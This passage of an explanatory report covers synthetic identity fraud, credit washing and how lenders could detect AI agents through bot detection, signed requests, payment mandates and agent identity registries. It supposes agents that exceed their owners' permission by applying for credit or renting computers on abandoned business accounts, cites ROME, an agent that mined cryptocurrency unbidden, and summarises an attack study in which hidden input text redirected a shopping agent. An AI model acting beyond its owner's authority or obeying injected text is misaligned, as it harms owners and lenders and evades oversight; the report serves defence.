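In the study, 19.8 million accounts, nearly four in five, shared a phone number, card or other hard identifier with at least one other account. The remaining 5.2 million or so were each alone in their unit, and made up about 68 percent of the 7.7 million units. Unless most of the platform's users are criminals, a shared identifier is usually innocent, so the bank has to look at what else is unusual about the group.

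Link analysis works on companies too. *GOTCHA! Network-Based Fraud Detection for Social Security Fraud* (2016) looked for companies that deliberately go bankrupt to avoid paying social security contributions, which is close to a corporate bust-out. It linked companies that had shared resources and spread suspicion from known frauds along those links, taking time into account. A new company that has taken over the resources of several failed ones can therefore look suspicious before it has missed a payment.

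### How long linked accounts last

A calculation shows why links matter so much. If a lender has a 3 percent chance each month of discovering that a synthetic account is fake, the account's chance of going undetected for 18 months is 0.97¹⁸, or about 58 percent.

If a criminal runs ten such accounts and finding one exposes them all, the group survives a month only if all ten escape detection. The probability of that is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74 percent, and over 18 months it falls to 0.97¹⁸⁰, or about 0.4 percent. The group has an even chance of lasting little more than two months, compared with almost two years for a single account.

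| Monthly chance of finding each account | One account survives 18 months | Ten linked accounts survive 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 16% |
| 3% | 58% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 40% | 0.01% |

The 3 percent rate is illustrative, and the calculation assumes it stays the same every month, although a quiet account is probably harder to find than one with a fast-growing balance. The calculation also assumes that the lender always follows the links at once, and that its chances of finding each account are independent. If a new fraud model would catch either all ten accounts or none, the group could have the same 58 percent chance of surviving as a single account.

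If the accounts share nothing visible, the chance that all ten survive is still 0.4 percent, because the lender will almost certainly find at least one. But the criminal loses only one account with each discovery. On average, 5.8 of the ten remain after 18 months, compared with 0.04 when they are linked. At $15,000 per account, the survivors could cost lenders about $87,000 if the accounts are unlinked and about $600 if they are linked.

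Keeping accounts fully separate is expensive, and some detection methods don't rely on shared details. *Identifying Linked Fraudulent Activities Using GraphConvolution Network* (2021) describes a model that learns from a few known frauds and finds attempts with similar behavior, even when they have no strong link or shared attribute. Similar behavior is weaker evidence than a shared bank account, though, because millions of honest people pay their bills the day after payday.

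### What banks share and report

A criminal can also spread accounts over several lenders. Suppose the ten accounts are at five lenders, two at each, and each lender can link only the two accounts it holds. A pair survives 18 months with probability 0.97³⁶, or about 33 percent, so an average of 3.3 accounts remain. If the lenders pooled what they knew, the average would fall back to 0.04.

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets institutions voluntarily share information with each other. Section 314(a) lets law enforcement agencies request information from participating institutions in money laundering and terrorism investigations, through a process managed by FinCEN, but investigators must already have a suspect. Smaller institutions told the Federal Reserve that their partnerships on synthetic identity fraud had been successful.

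Banks must also file suspicious activity reports on certain behavior related to money laundering, but according to the Federal Reserve, they usually do not have to provide the same information about losses they attribute to fraud. The reports go to FinCEN, not to other lenders, so a bank can report a synthetic identity while the identity's other cards stay open. Federal law forbids the bank from telling the customer about the report. This protects investigations but can leave an honest customer without an explanation when a bank closes their account.

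When banks share suspicions, they spread mistakes as well as discoveries. Suppose an honest customer has accounts at five banks, and each bank has a 0.1 percent chance per month of wrongly deciding that she is synthetic. If each bank acts only on its own decision, her chance of losing any particular account over 18 months is about 1.8 percent. If all five act on any one bank's decision, her chance of losing every account is about 8.6 percent. Banks that share suspicions therefore need a way to check them and withdraw the wrong ones.

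### What fraud models learn from bad labels

A fraud model learns from past accounts that the lender has labeled fraudulent or genuine. Lenders often book a bust-out as ordinary bad debt, so many of the labels are wrong. In *Is Bust-Out Fraud Hiding as Bad Debt on Your Balance Sheet?*, FICO, which sells fraud detection, cites analysts' estimates that 10 to 15 percent of banks' unsecured bad debt is bust-out fraud. The estimates include real people who borrow in their own names with no intention of repaying, so they are not estimates of synthetic identity fraud.

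Suppose a lender has 10,000 defaults, of which 1,000 are bust-outs, but its staff have labeled only 200 of the bust-outs as fraud. A perfect model would flag all 1,000 and nobody else. But when the lender checked those flags against its own labels, 800 would look like mistakes, and the model would appear to be right only 20 percent of the time. A worse model that flagged only the 200 labeled cases would get a perfect score, so the lender would probably choose it.

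Correcting the labels on old defaults would help, but it would miss the sleepers, which are labeled as good customers in the training data until they stop paying. If TransUnion's estimate is roughly right, most synthetic accounts are sleepers at any given time.

Confirmation that a payment was fraudulent also arrives late. *SR-Fraud* (2026) tested payment fraud models on a stream of transactions that included a sudden coordinated attack, which made up 206 of one week's 235 confirmed frauds. Conventional models missed much of the attack because their training data predated it, and periodic retraining helped little. A system built around a language model, which assessed payments from their recent context, caught 41.7 percentage points more of the attack than the conventional model that was not retrained. The frauds were confirmed only after the test had ended. For a sleeper account, confirmation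 may take years, with no burst of activity in the meantime.

### Credit washing

A default normally stays on a credit file for seven years. After a bust-out, fraudsters can borrow again under the same synthetic identity much sooner by credit washing, which means removing accurate bad debts from the file through false claims, usually of identity theft. Real people with bad debts also do this, as do credit repair companies acting for them.

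Credit washing relies on a protection for victims of identity theft. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a bureau to block a debt within four business days of receiving a properly documented claim that the debt resulted from identity theft. According to ProSight, a financial industry association, the borrower's score then tends to rise. Nawrocki (2025), in *As Credit Washing Surges, TransUnion Fights Back*, notes that a lender or bureau can refuse or later reverse the block if it can prove misrepresentation, but often can't do so in time. The Federal Reserve adds that some fraudsters send so many claims at once that the institution cannot investigate them all before the deadline.

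Claims also became easier to make in 2017, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) stopped requiring a police report. Experts told the Federal Reserve that this change may have contributed to the growth in disputes.

TransUnion tracks "atypical suppressions", written-off debts that no longer count toward a credit score because someone has reported them as fraud:

| End of | All suppressed debts | Part suppressed at consumers' request |
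|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.4 billion | $533 million |
| 2022 | $14.1 billion | $451 million |
| 2023 | $18.2 billion | $422 million |
| 2024 | $24.4 billion | $923 million |
| 2025 | $31.1 billion | $2.2 billion |

The part that consumers requested directly from the bureaus grew by 138 percent in 2025 but was still only about 7 percent of the $31.1 billion total. Lenders reported the rest. Some lenders may have accepted false claims from customers, but the total also includes debts that thieves ran up in other people's names. The total is therefore an upper limit on credit washing in TransUnion's data, and probably far above the actual amount.

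TransUnion's own figures also differ. FF News' *TransUnion Responds to Growing Challenge of Credit Washing* gives the company's earlier estimate for the end of 2025 as $10 billion of erased debt and about 5 percent of US consumers affected. The $10 billion is less than a third of the later total, so the two figures probably cover different sets of debts.

In the same announcement, TransUnion said that people with suppressed debts were 3.5 times as likely to default on a new account within a year as people with no credit washing activity. Suppressed debts therefore help predict default, but this doesn't show that the claims were false. Most people in the comparison group have presumably never had a debt written off. A fairer test would compare people whose written-off debts were suppressed with people whose written-off debts were still visible.

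### False claims and genuine victims

The Consumer Data Industry Association, which represents the bureaus, complained of "rampant abuse" of identity theft blocking. CDIA (2025) blamed credit repair companies that encourage people to file false reports. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC 2026), which campaigns for borrowers, instead describes credit reports as full of errors, including debts left by identity thieves, and criticizes the bureaus for handling disputes automatically. It cites an FTC study in which one in five consumers had a verified error and one in 20 had a serious one.

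Both sides can cite the same large volume of complaints. PYMNTS's *Credit Reporting Breakdowns Drive CFPB Complaint Wave* (2026) reports that about 5.8 million of the 6.6 million complaints the CFPB received in 2025 concerned credit or consumer reporting. Some of these complaints are clearly organized. Frank on Fraud's *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database*, a post on an industry blog, found that 5,097 people in 32 states had used the same dramatic story of identity theft within 309 days. This is strong evidence that they used a template, and it makes many of the claims doubtful. But a genuine victim who can't write a legal complaint may also use a template.

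The CFPB has since required people who create complaint accounts online to verify both an email address and a mobile number, and has stated more clearly that third parties must disclose their involvement. These steps make mass filing harder without requiring victims to provide more proof of the theft.

Companies have a practical reason to accept doubtful claims. In *The Next FCRA Frontier* (2025), a podcast by the law firm Troutman, a lawyer recommends automatically blocking a debt at "even the hint of identity theft" because this is simpler to administer. If many lenders follow such advice, that could partly explain why they report a large share of suppressions themselves.

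In *Reyes v. Equifax*, a federal appeals court held that Equifax was not liable for failing to delete an account that a consumer had disputed as identity theft. Rubinov (2025), writing for a law firm that represents consumers, argues in *Sworn Truth, Ignored* that the decision weakens protection for people who swear they are victims.

The CFPB considered changing the definition of identity theft, but Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) reports that the agency took no further action after the comment period ended in April 2025.

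Synthetic identities make these disputes harder to judge. An invented person can't be a victim of identity theft, so a claim in that person's name is always false. But if the file uses a real child's Social Security number, the child is entitled to have the same debts removed from their record. The bureau has to work out whether the dispute comes from the child or from someone using the invented identity.

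TransUnion's credit washing score uses a history of suppressed debts to predict default. It could expose an identity that someone has washed and reused, but it could also count against a genuine victim of identity theft, whose file may contain the same kind of suppression.

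## Which signals would catch an AI agent

Most signals that banks and credit bureaus rely on are facts about the borrower, which stay the same whoever fills in the forms. If a criminal uses an AI agent to apply on behalf of an invented borrower, that borrower still does not exist. If an agent uses a real person's or company's account, the borrower is real, so identity checks have nothing false to find. The bank then has to work out whether the owner approved what the agent did, whether the spending makes sense for that customer, and whether a company still has an owner who is paying attention.

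Nobody has publicly documented an agent building up credit by itself, so much of this comparison is inference. "Evidence" marks a fact that someone has measured or documented, usually in cases involving people rather than agents. The last column is for an agent that uses its owner's account, which is probably its easiest route. If the agent invented a borrower instead, most of the first column would apply.

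| Signal | Criminal's agent, invented borrower | Agent with a real holder's permission | Agent acting for no one, on its owner's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, birth date and Social Security number do not match | Holds: they belong to no single person (inference) | Nothing false to find (inference) | Nothing false to find (inference) |
| No relatives, vehicles or other life outside the credit file | Holds for many synthetic identities (evidence) | Does not apply: the holder has a past (inference) | Does not apply: the owner has a past (inference) |
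| Address, phone or bank account shared with other borrowers | Holds: fraud rings reuse them (evidence) | Any sharing is usually innocent (inference) | Little to link, with one account (inference) |
| Software at the keyboard | Holds, but does not show a crime (evidence) | Holds just as well, so it causes false positives (evidence) | Holds, but does not show whose wishes the agent follows (inference) |
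| Spending or borrowing that does not fit the past | Holds at the bust-out, often too late (evidence) | Appears only after mistakes or real changes (inference) | Holds if the agent buys things the owner never bought (inference) |
| No record of the owner's permission | Little use: no honest owner exists (inference) | A record can exist, but most accounts lack one (inference) | Holds for whatever the owner never approved (inference) |
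| Nobody who can answer for the account | Holds: debt collectors find no one (evidence) | Does not apply: the owner answers (inference) | Holds if the owner has gone or knows nothing of the debt (inference) |
| Unexplained use of rented computers | Seldom relevant (inference) | Often innocent, especially at software firms (inference) | Holds (evidence from one case) |

### An invented borrower run by software

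The better signals compare an application with records that other people keep. A fraudster's agent has no more power over those records than a human assistant would, so it can't give an invented person relatives, a birth record or a car. It can keep the credit file tidy, but the file still begins with the first application.

Documents are now easy to forge, so a lender with a limited budget should rely more on records held by third parties than on documents the applicant sends in.

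If cheaper labor doubled the share of applicants who are invented from 0.5 to 1 percent, an applicant showing a signal seven times as common among invented applicants as among genuine ones would have a 6.6 percent chance of being invented, up from 3.4 percent. Lenders would wrongly suspect fewer people for each fraud they caught, but they would probably still lose more money.

### A real account with the wrong operator

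In a hypothetical case, the owner of a small bakery has moved abroad and lost interest, but an AI agent still handles the paperwork. The company exists, its tax number is valid, and it has paid suppliers on time for ten years. The agent logs in with the right password from the usual computer. If it applies for a second card in the company's name, every identity check will correctly confirm that the company is real and the login is valid.

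The bank should first check what authority the agent has. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the technical literature, distinguishes between whom an agent acts for and how much that person has allowed it to do, and a service needs to know both. An ordinary password shows neither, because it works equally well for the owner, an employee and a program. Before it grants new credit, the bank can ask the owner by phone or by a letter to the owner's home. That would probably expose the second card at once, unless the owner never answers, in which case the bank has a reason to wait.

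Unusual spending is another signal. If a capable processor rents for about $3 an hour, running one all month costs roughly $2,200. For a bakery that normally puts $3,000 a month on its card, that is a 73 percent increase, paid to a kind of supplier it has never used. The same purchase would be unremarkable at a software company. A smaller bill might not stand out at either firm, but the agent would get much less computing time.

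Even a signal that catches most of these agents could produce many false alarms. Suppose agents operate a million business accounts at a large bank, and 100 of them have gone beyond what their owners allow. A signal that catches 80 of the 100 and flags 1 percent of the others will also flag about 10,000 honest customers. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts would have an agent that had exceeded its limits, so a flag would be enough reason for the bank to question the owner but not to freeze the account.

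Ownership is the hardest of the three to check. State unclaimed-property laws make US banks look for the owners of accounts inactive for several years, but an agent's use keeps an account active. US banks also no longer have to ask who owns an existing business customer each time it opens another account. Every year or two, a bank could ask a named owner of each small company to confirm that they still own it. Nobody seems to have tested how many abandoned companies this would find, and honest owners would see it as more paperwork.

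### Why automation tells a bank less than it used to

For years, banks had good reason to be suspicious when a program filled in an application form. The strength of that signal depends on how many honest customers use programs too. If software fills in 90 percent of fraudulent applications and 1 percent of honest ones, automation is 90 times as common among the fraudulent ones. If the honest share rises to 30 percent, automation is only 3 times as common among the fraudulent ones, and at 90 percent it is equally common in both groups, so the bank can't use it to tell them apart.

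Companies that supply lenders expect honest use of AI agents to grow. FICO's *Your Customer's AI Agents Are Coming* describes a demonstration at the company's conference in May 2026, in which an agent sought a 48-month car loan for a customer called Elaine. The agent brought three competing offers, passed a verification step and negotiated with the bank's own agents, which dropped a $250 fee. The exchange took 6.1 seconds. FICO staged the demonstration to sell software, so it is evidence of what banks are preparing for rather than what customers do now.

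*EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports a survey in which 56 percent of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37 percent would let it authorize payments. Automation during payment may therefore remain a useful signal for longer than automation during browsing.

Hostile automation is also growing. Visa's *From bot to buyer* reports a 25 percent rise in malicious bot-initiated transactions over six months, and 40 percent in the United States. These figures do not separate AI agents from simpler programs. Experian's *The New Identity Challenge* finds that legitimate and malicious agents often behave almost identically, and that existing filters often block agents acting for real customers. Experian has a commercial interest because it sells identity checks, but the similarity in behavior is plausible, since both kinds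 of agent often run on the same software.

### How well researchers can tell agents from people

Websites can often recognize an agent that does not announce itself. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested seven agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, on a purpose-built site where visitors booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum. Each agent ran about 1,000 times, and 56 students did the same tasks. A classifier that used only details of the browser and machine scored 0.82, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. One that used typing, scrolling and mouse movement scored 0.999. Cloudflare's commercial bot detection, which protects many websites, caught one of the seven agents.

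The near-perfect score is limited evidence that a bank could avoid mistaking real customers for agents. The researchers tested on about 109 sessions, a fifth of the 546 that the students produced. Even with no mistakes in 109 sessions, the true rate of mistaking people for agents could be almost 3 percent. At a bank with a million human visitors, that would mean nearly 30,000 errors. We also can't learn much from students at one university about customers who are 80 or who use a screen reader.

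Existing tools miss agents partly because they have only two categories, human and bot. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four detectors to sort visitors into these categories, then tested them on agents. Three of the four labeled between 30 and 39 percent of agent sessions as human. When the researchers added "agent" as a third category, the detectors they retrained labeled no agent sessions as human.

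The detectors behind that last result may partly have learned to tell tasks apart, because the human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, while the agents filled in forms, read pages and logged in. All 1,025 agent sessions also came from one model, Claude, operating a browser through one common kind of automation software. Choudhary and colleagues trace the signal to that software rather than to the model's reasoning, so the result may not carry over to agents built differently.

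Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) went further in *Whose Agent Are You?* and identified which agent was visiting. On a site they controlled, they combined network data with behavior to distinguish six types of agent from one another, from people and from ordinary web crawlers with 100 percent accuracy. The method was much less reliable early in a visit, scoring just over 0.6 after three page requests. Lenders could add the type of agent to their link analysis. Two hundred thin-file applicants who all arrive through the same obscure agent in one month deserve a closer look, though it would mean almost nothing if they all used ChatGPT.

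Device checks have a similar problem. Manus, an agent that runs on its company's servers, presented the same browser and machine details in about 97 percent of the sessions that Wang and colleagues recorded. A bank could mistake thousands of unrelated customers of such a service for one person using one computer.

Website operators may also want to know whether a visitor that calls itself an agent uses a language model. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) proposes reading-comprehension questions that are easy for language models but hard for simple scripts. Eight models answered with 96.5 percent accuracy. In a second test, with twelve people and nine automated setups, behavior alone identified the kind of visitor 95.8 percent of the time. This could protect a busy website from junk traffic, but it would do little for a lender, because fraudsters' agents and honest customers' agents both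 use language models.

### Signed requests and the card networks' schemes

Honest agents can identify themselves so that websites don't have to guess. Web Bot Auth, the method behind several schemes, works roughly as follows. A company that runs agents creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one private and registers the other publicly. Its agent signs each request to a website with the private key. The signature covers the site and page, the time, an expiry time and a single-use number, which makes an old request hard to reuse. The website looks up the public key and uses it to check the signature. The sample signature in Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* expires after an hour.

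Visa built its Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, on Web Bot Auth. The protocol lets merchants recognize agents that Visa has approved, according to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications*. Mastercard's counterpart is called Agent Pay. Cloudflare checks agents' signatures for merchants, so merchants do not have to change their own systems. PPC Land's *Cloudflare partners with Visa and Mastercard to secure AI agent shopping* describes a planned setting that would admit every agent registered with either network, and reports that American Express will also use Web Bot Auth. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* reported a new version of Visa CLI, Visa's wallet for agents.

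A valid signature proves that the request came from someone who holds a registered key. Xu and Li point out that a plain script could hold the same key, so the signature doesn't prove that a model took part. It also doesn't show that the cardholder wanted this particular purchase.

### Signed payment mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates to show who authorized an agent's purchase. Google announced it in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard, PayPal and American Express. AP2's overview gives unclear liability as a reason for the protocol, because authorization is otherwise hard to show when an agent buys the wrong thing.

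Valentin's *The Agent Economy* explains the three signed records that AP2 uses. Suppose a user asks for a printer costing no more than $200. The intent mandate records the request and the limit. The cart mandate records what the agent chose, such as a $179 printer from a named shop. The payment mandate records the amount and how to charge it. The user approves the cart if present, and otherwise relies on the limits in the intent mandate.

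Mastercard introduced its version, Verifiable Intent, on March 5, 2026. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* says it combines the customer's identity, the customer's instructions and the outcome in one tamper-resistant record for use in disputes. When the customer isn't present for a purchase, the record is meant to give the merchant enough information to decide whether to ask for confirmation, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google*.

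Google and Mastercard have given both designs to the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys. An Alliance group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is turning the designs into shared specifications, and a second group, led by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how agents log in. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, has drafted a way for banks and merchants to look up what a customer authorized. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*, the draft is out for consultation and nobody has to adopt it yet.

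A mandate can be genuine and still not reflect what the user wanted. Valentin cites *Whispers of Wealth*, an attack study of AP2 in which text hidden in an agent's input changed how the agent ranked products in every attempt. The agent could then choose the wrong seller and still produce valid records of the purchase.

Company accounts raise another problem, because the person who signs may have no right to commit the company. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking each action against the organization's current record of who may do what. The system would set aside part of the agent's spending limit before issuing a single-use credential. If the bakery's owner had capped its agent at $500 per payment and $2,000 a month, a fifth $500 payment that month would fail even though it was within the per-payment cap.

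The largest gap for credit is that these schemes concern purchases. None would require a mandate when an agent applies for a card or loan in its owner's name. A lender could adopt the idea and refuse new credit without the owner's signed approval of the amount and purpose. That would help most against an agent acting on no one's behalf, provided the agent can't sign for the owner.

### Binding an agent to a person

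Someone also has to link the keys to a person. Experian proposes tying each agent to a verified person or business (a "human-to-agent" link), recording that link in a registry others can check, and giving the agent a trust score that changes with its behavior. The industry calls this Know Your Agent, after know-your-customer (KYC) checks. EMVCo may add a version of it to later publications.

*Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (2026) finds that current systems enforce no link between a human and an agent when they issue the digital token that lets the agent act. It proposes tying the agent's identifier to its user's biometrics (physical features such as a face or fingerprint). Checks between agents are often even weaker. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol, each agent presents a card describing itself, and *AIP* (2026) points out that nothing in the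 protocol confirms the identity on the card.

In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reviewed the main standards and found none that follows an agent from registration to retirement. They cite a finding that only 21.9 percent of organizations give agents their own identities, while 45.6 percent run them on shared keys. If five of a company's agents share one key, the bank's records cannot show which of them made a payment. Otsuka and colleagues also stress that a credential can confirm what an agent is but not what it will do.

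A link to a human would show that a real person approved the agent on a certain day. It would still show that after the owner walked away, even though the permission was out of date. Permissions that lapse unless the owner renews them would handle the abandoned bakery better than permissions that last until somebody cancels them. However, some honest businesses' bills will go unpaid because the owner forgot to renew.

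### Agents that do not declare themselves

All of these identification schemes are voluntary, as Wang and colleagues emphasize. A bank can infer little from a missing signature while most honest agents lack one too. Suppose criminals' agents never sign. If 20 percent of honest agents sign, missing signatures are only 1.25 times as common among criminals' agents as among honest ones. If 99 percent of honest agents sign, the ratio is 100. A missing signature could therefore become a strong signal, but only after nearly all honest agents sign.

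Even then, the bank has to realize that the visitor is an agent, because nobody expects a signature from a human customer. Behavioral detection and signed identities are therefore more useful together, since detection picks out likely agents and signatures let honest ones identify themselves.

### Lenders that know only a wallet

On-chain lenders usually know only a borrower's wallet, so they can't compare an application with Social Security or vehicle records. But they can trace payments between wallets on a public ledger, without needing a bank to share its data. If ten borrowers all received their first money from one wallet, a lender can treat them as a single borrower until it learns otherwise. Tracing payments still doesn't show whether that borrower is a person, a person's agent or an agent acting for no one.

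The name behind a wallet is more likely to turn up where digital coins are exchanged for ordinary money, because US exchanges must identify their customers. Companies that issue stablecoins can also freeze coins at a given address. But exchanges and issuers need a reason to act, and a wallet that repays small loans on time doesn't give them one.

Some purchases no longer need an account. With x402, a protocol that Coinbase started, a website responds to an agent's request with a price, the agent pays in stablecoin, and the site delivers. Coinbase counted more than 169 million such payments by 590,000 buyers in the first year, according to Valentin. A recent month brought about 75 million payments worth $24 million, an average of 32 cents each. The seller may learn nothing about the buyer except the wallet address. The sums are tiny at present, but an agent buying services this way would leave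 no trace in a bank's records.

### Checks by computing providers

An agent acting for no one needs somewhere to run, so a company that rents out computers may notice activity that a bank cannot see. The clearest example so far is ROME, an agent that mined cryptocurrency. Security alerts exposed it without any bank's help, but it was running on its developer's own systems, where staff had good reason to investigate.

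A commercial cloud provider knows the customer's name and payment method and can see how heavily the customer uses its machines. Large cloud companies commonly limit how many advanced processors a new account can rent until they approve more. They also look for stolen accounts and unauthorized cryptocurrency mining. If an abandoned company suddenly rents powerful processors, the provider could ask whether the owner knows, as a bank should.

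US rules give cloud providers little reason to check their customers more closely. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and record how they pay. Even under that proposal, a provider would have learned little about an American company beyond its nationality. A general duty to identify customers would help against invented companies, but a real company with an absent owner would pass the provider's checks, as it would a bank's.

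The company that supplies the agent's model can see more than either of them. It processes the instructions and the forms, so it could notice an agent maintaining fifty borrowers or hiding an account from its owner. Anthropic discovered from how its own model was being used that someone was building a synthetic identity service. This kind of detection works only while the agent relies on a model that a company runs. Nobody supervises a downloaded model in the same way, and the provider of the machines it runs on normally can't see what it is doing.

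### Objections on privacy, exclusion and cost

Detection that relies on typing and mouse movement can also identify people. Crichton and colleagues, whose work Kang and colleagues cite, studied 150,000 users over two years and found that people lost 78 to 85 percent of their anonymity within the first minute of a browsing session. That loss matters more when a vendor follows the same person across thousands of websites than when a single bank records a loan applicant and deletes the recordings, because the applicant has already given the bank a name and Social Security number.

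Registries can also reveal business information. In Sharif's payment draft, anyone could look up an agent's number of payments, success rate and days in operation without logging in. A competitor could use this to estimate how a one-person company is doing. Limiting full answers to firms about to deal with the agent would reduce the problem but make independent checks of the registry harder.

With biometric links, people worry instead that nobody can replace a leaked fingerprint. Passkeys partly address this because the phone checks the face or fingerprint itself and sends the website only a signature. A lender that needs to know which person approved an agent would still have to check an identity document at least once.

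Exclusion is the stronger objection. A bank that blocks automation would shut out people who cannot use a mouse or who find forms difficult, and they may have the most to gain from an agent. Some of them already use software that makes their browsing look unusual. Automation is also now weak evidence about a person's honesty, so the reasonable policy is to treat it as a reason for another check and never as grounds for refusal. Small developers could suffer too if merchants admit only agents that Visa or Mastercard has approved. Shared standards would help others join, but large companies hold most of the leading positions in the groups that write them.

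The cost depends on which check a bank chooses. At $10 a call, the bank with a million agent-operated accounts would spend about $100,000 to call the owners of the roughly 10,000 accounts it flagged. It would find 80 real cases, at a cost of about $1,260 each. That is much less than the $15,000 that Auriemma estimated lenders lost on an average synthetic account, but the balance on an agent's unauthorized card might be only a few hundred dollars. A bank could reasonably call only about new credit and large changes in spending, and send the other flagged owners an automatic notice.
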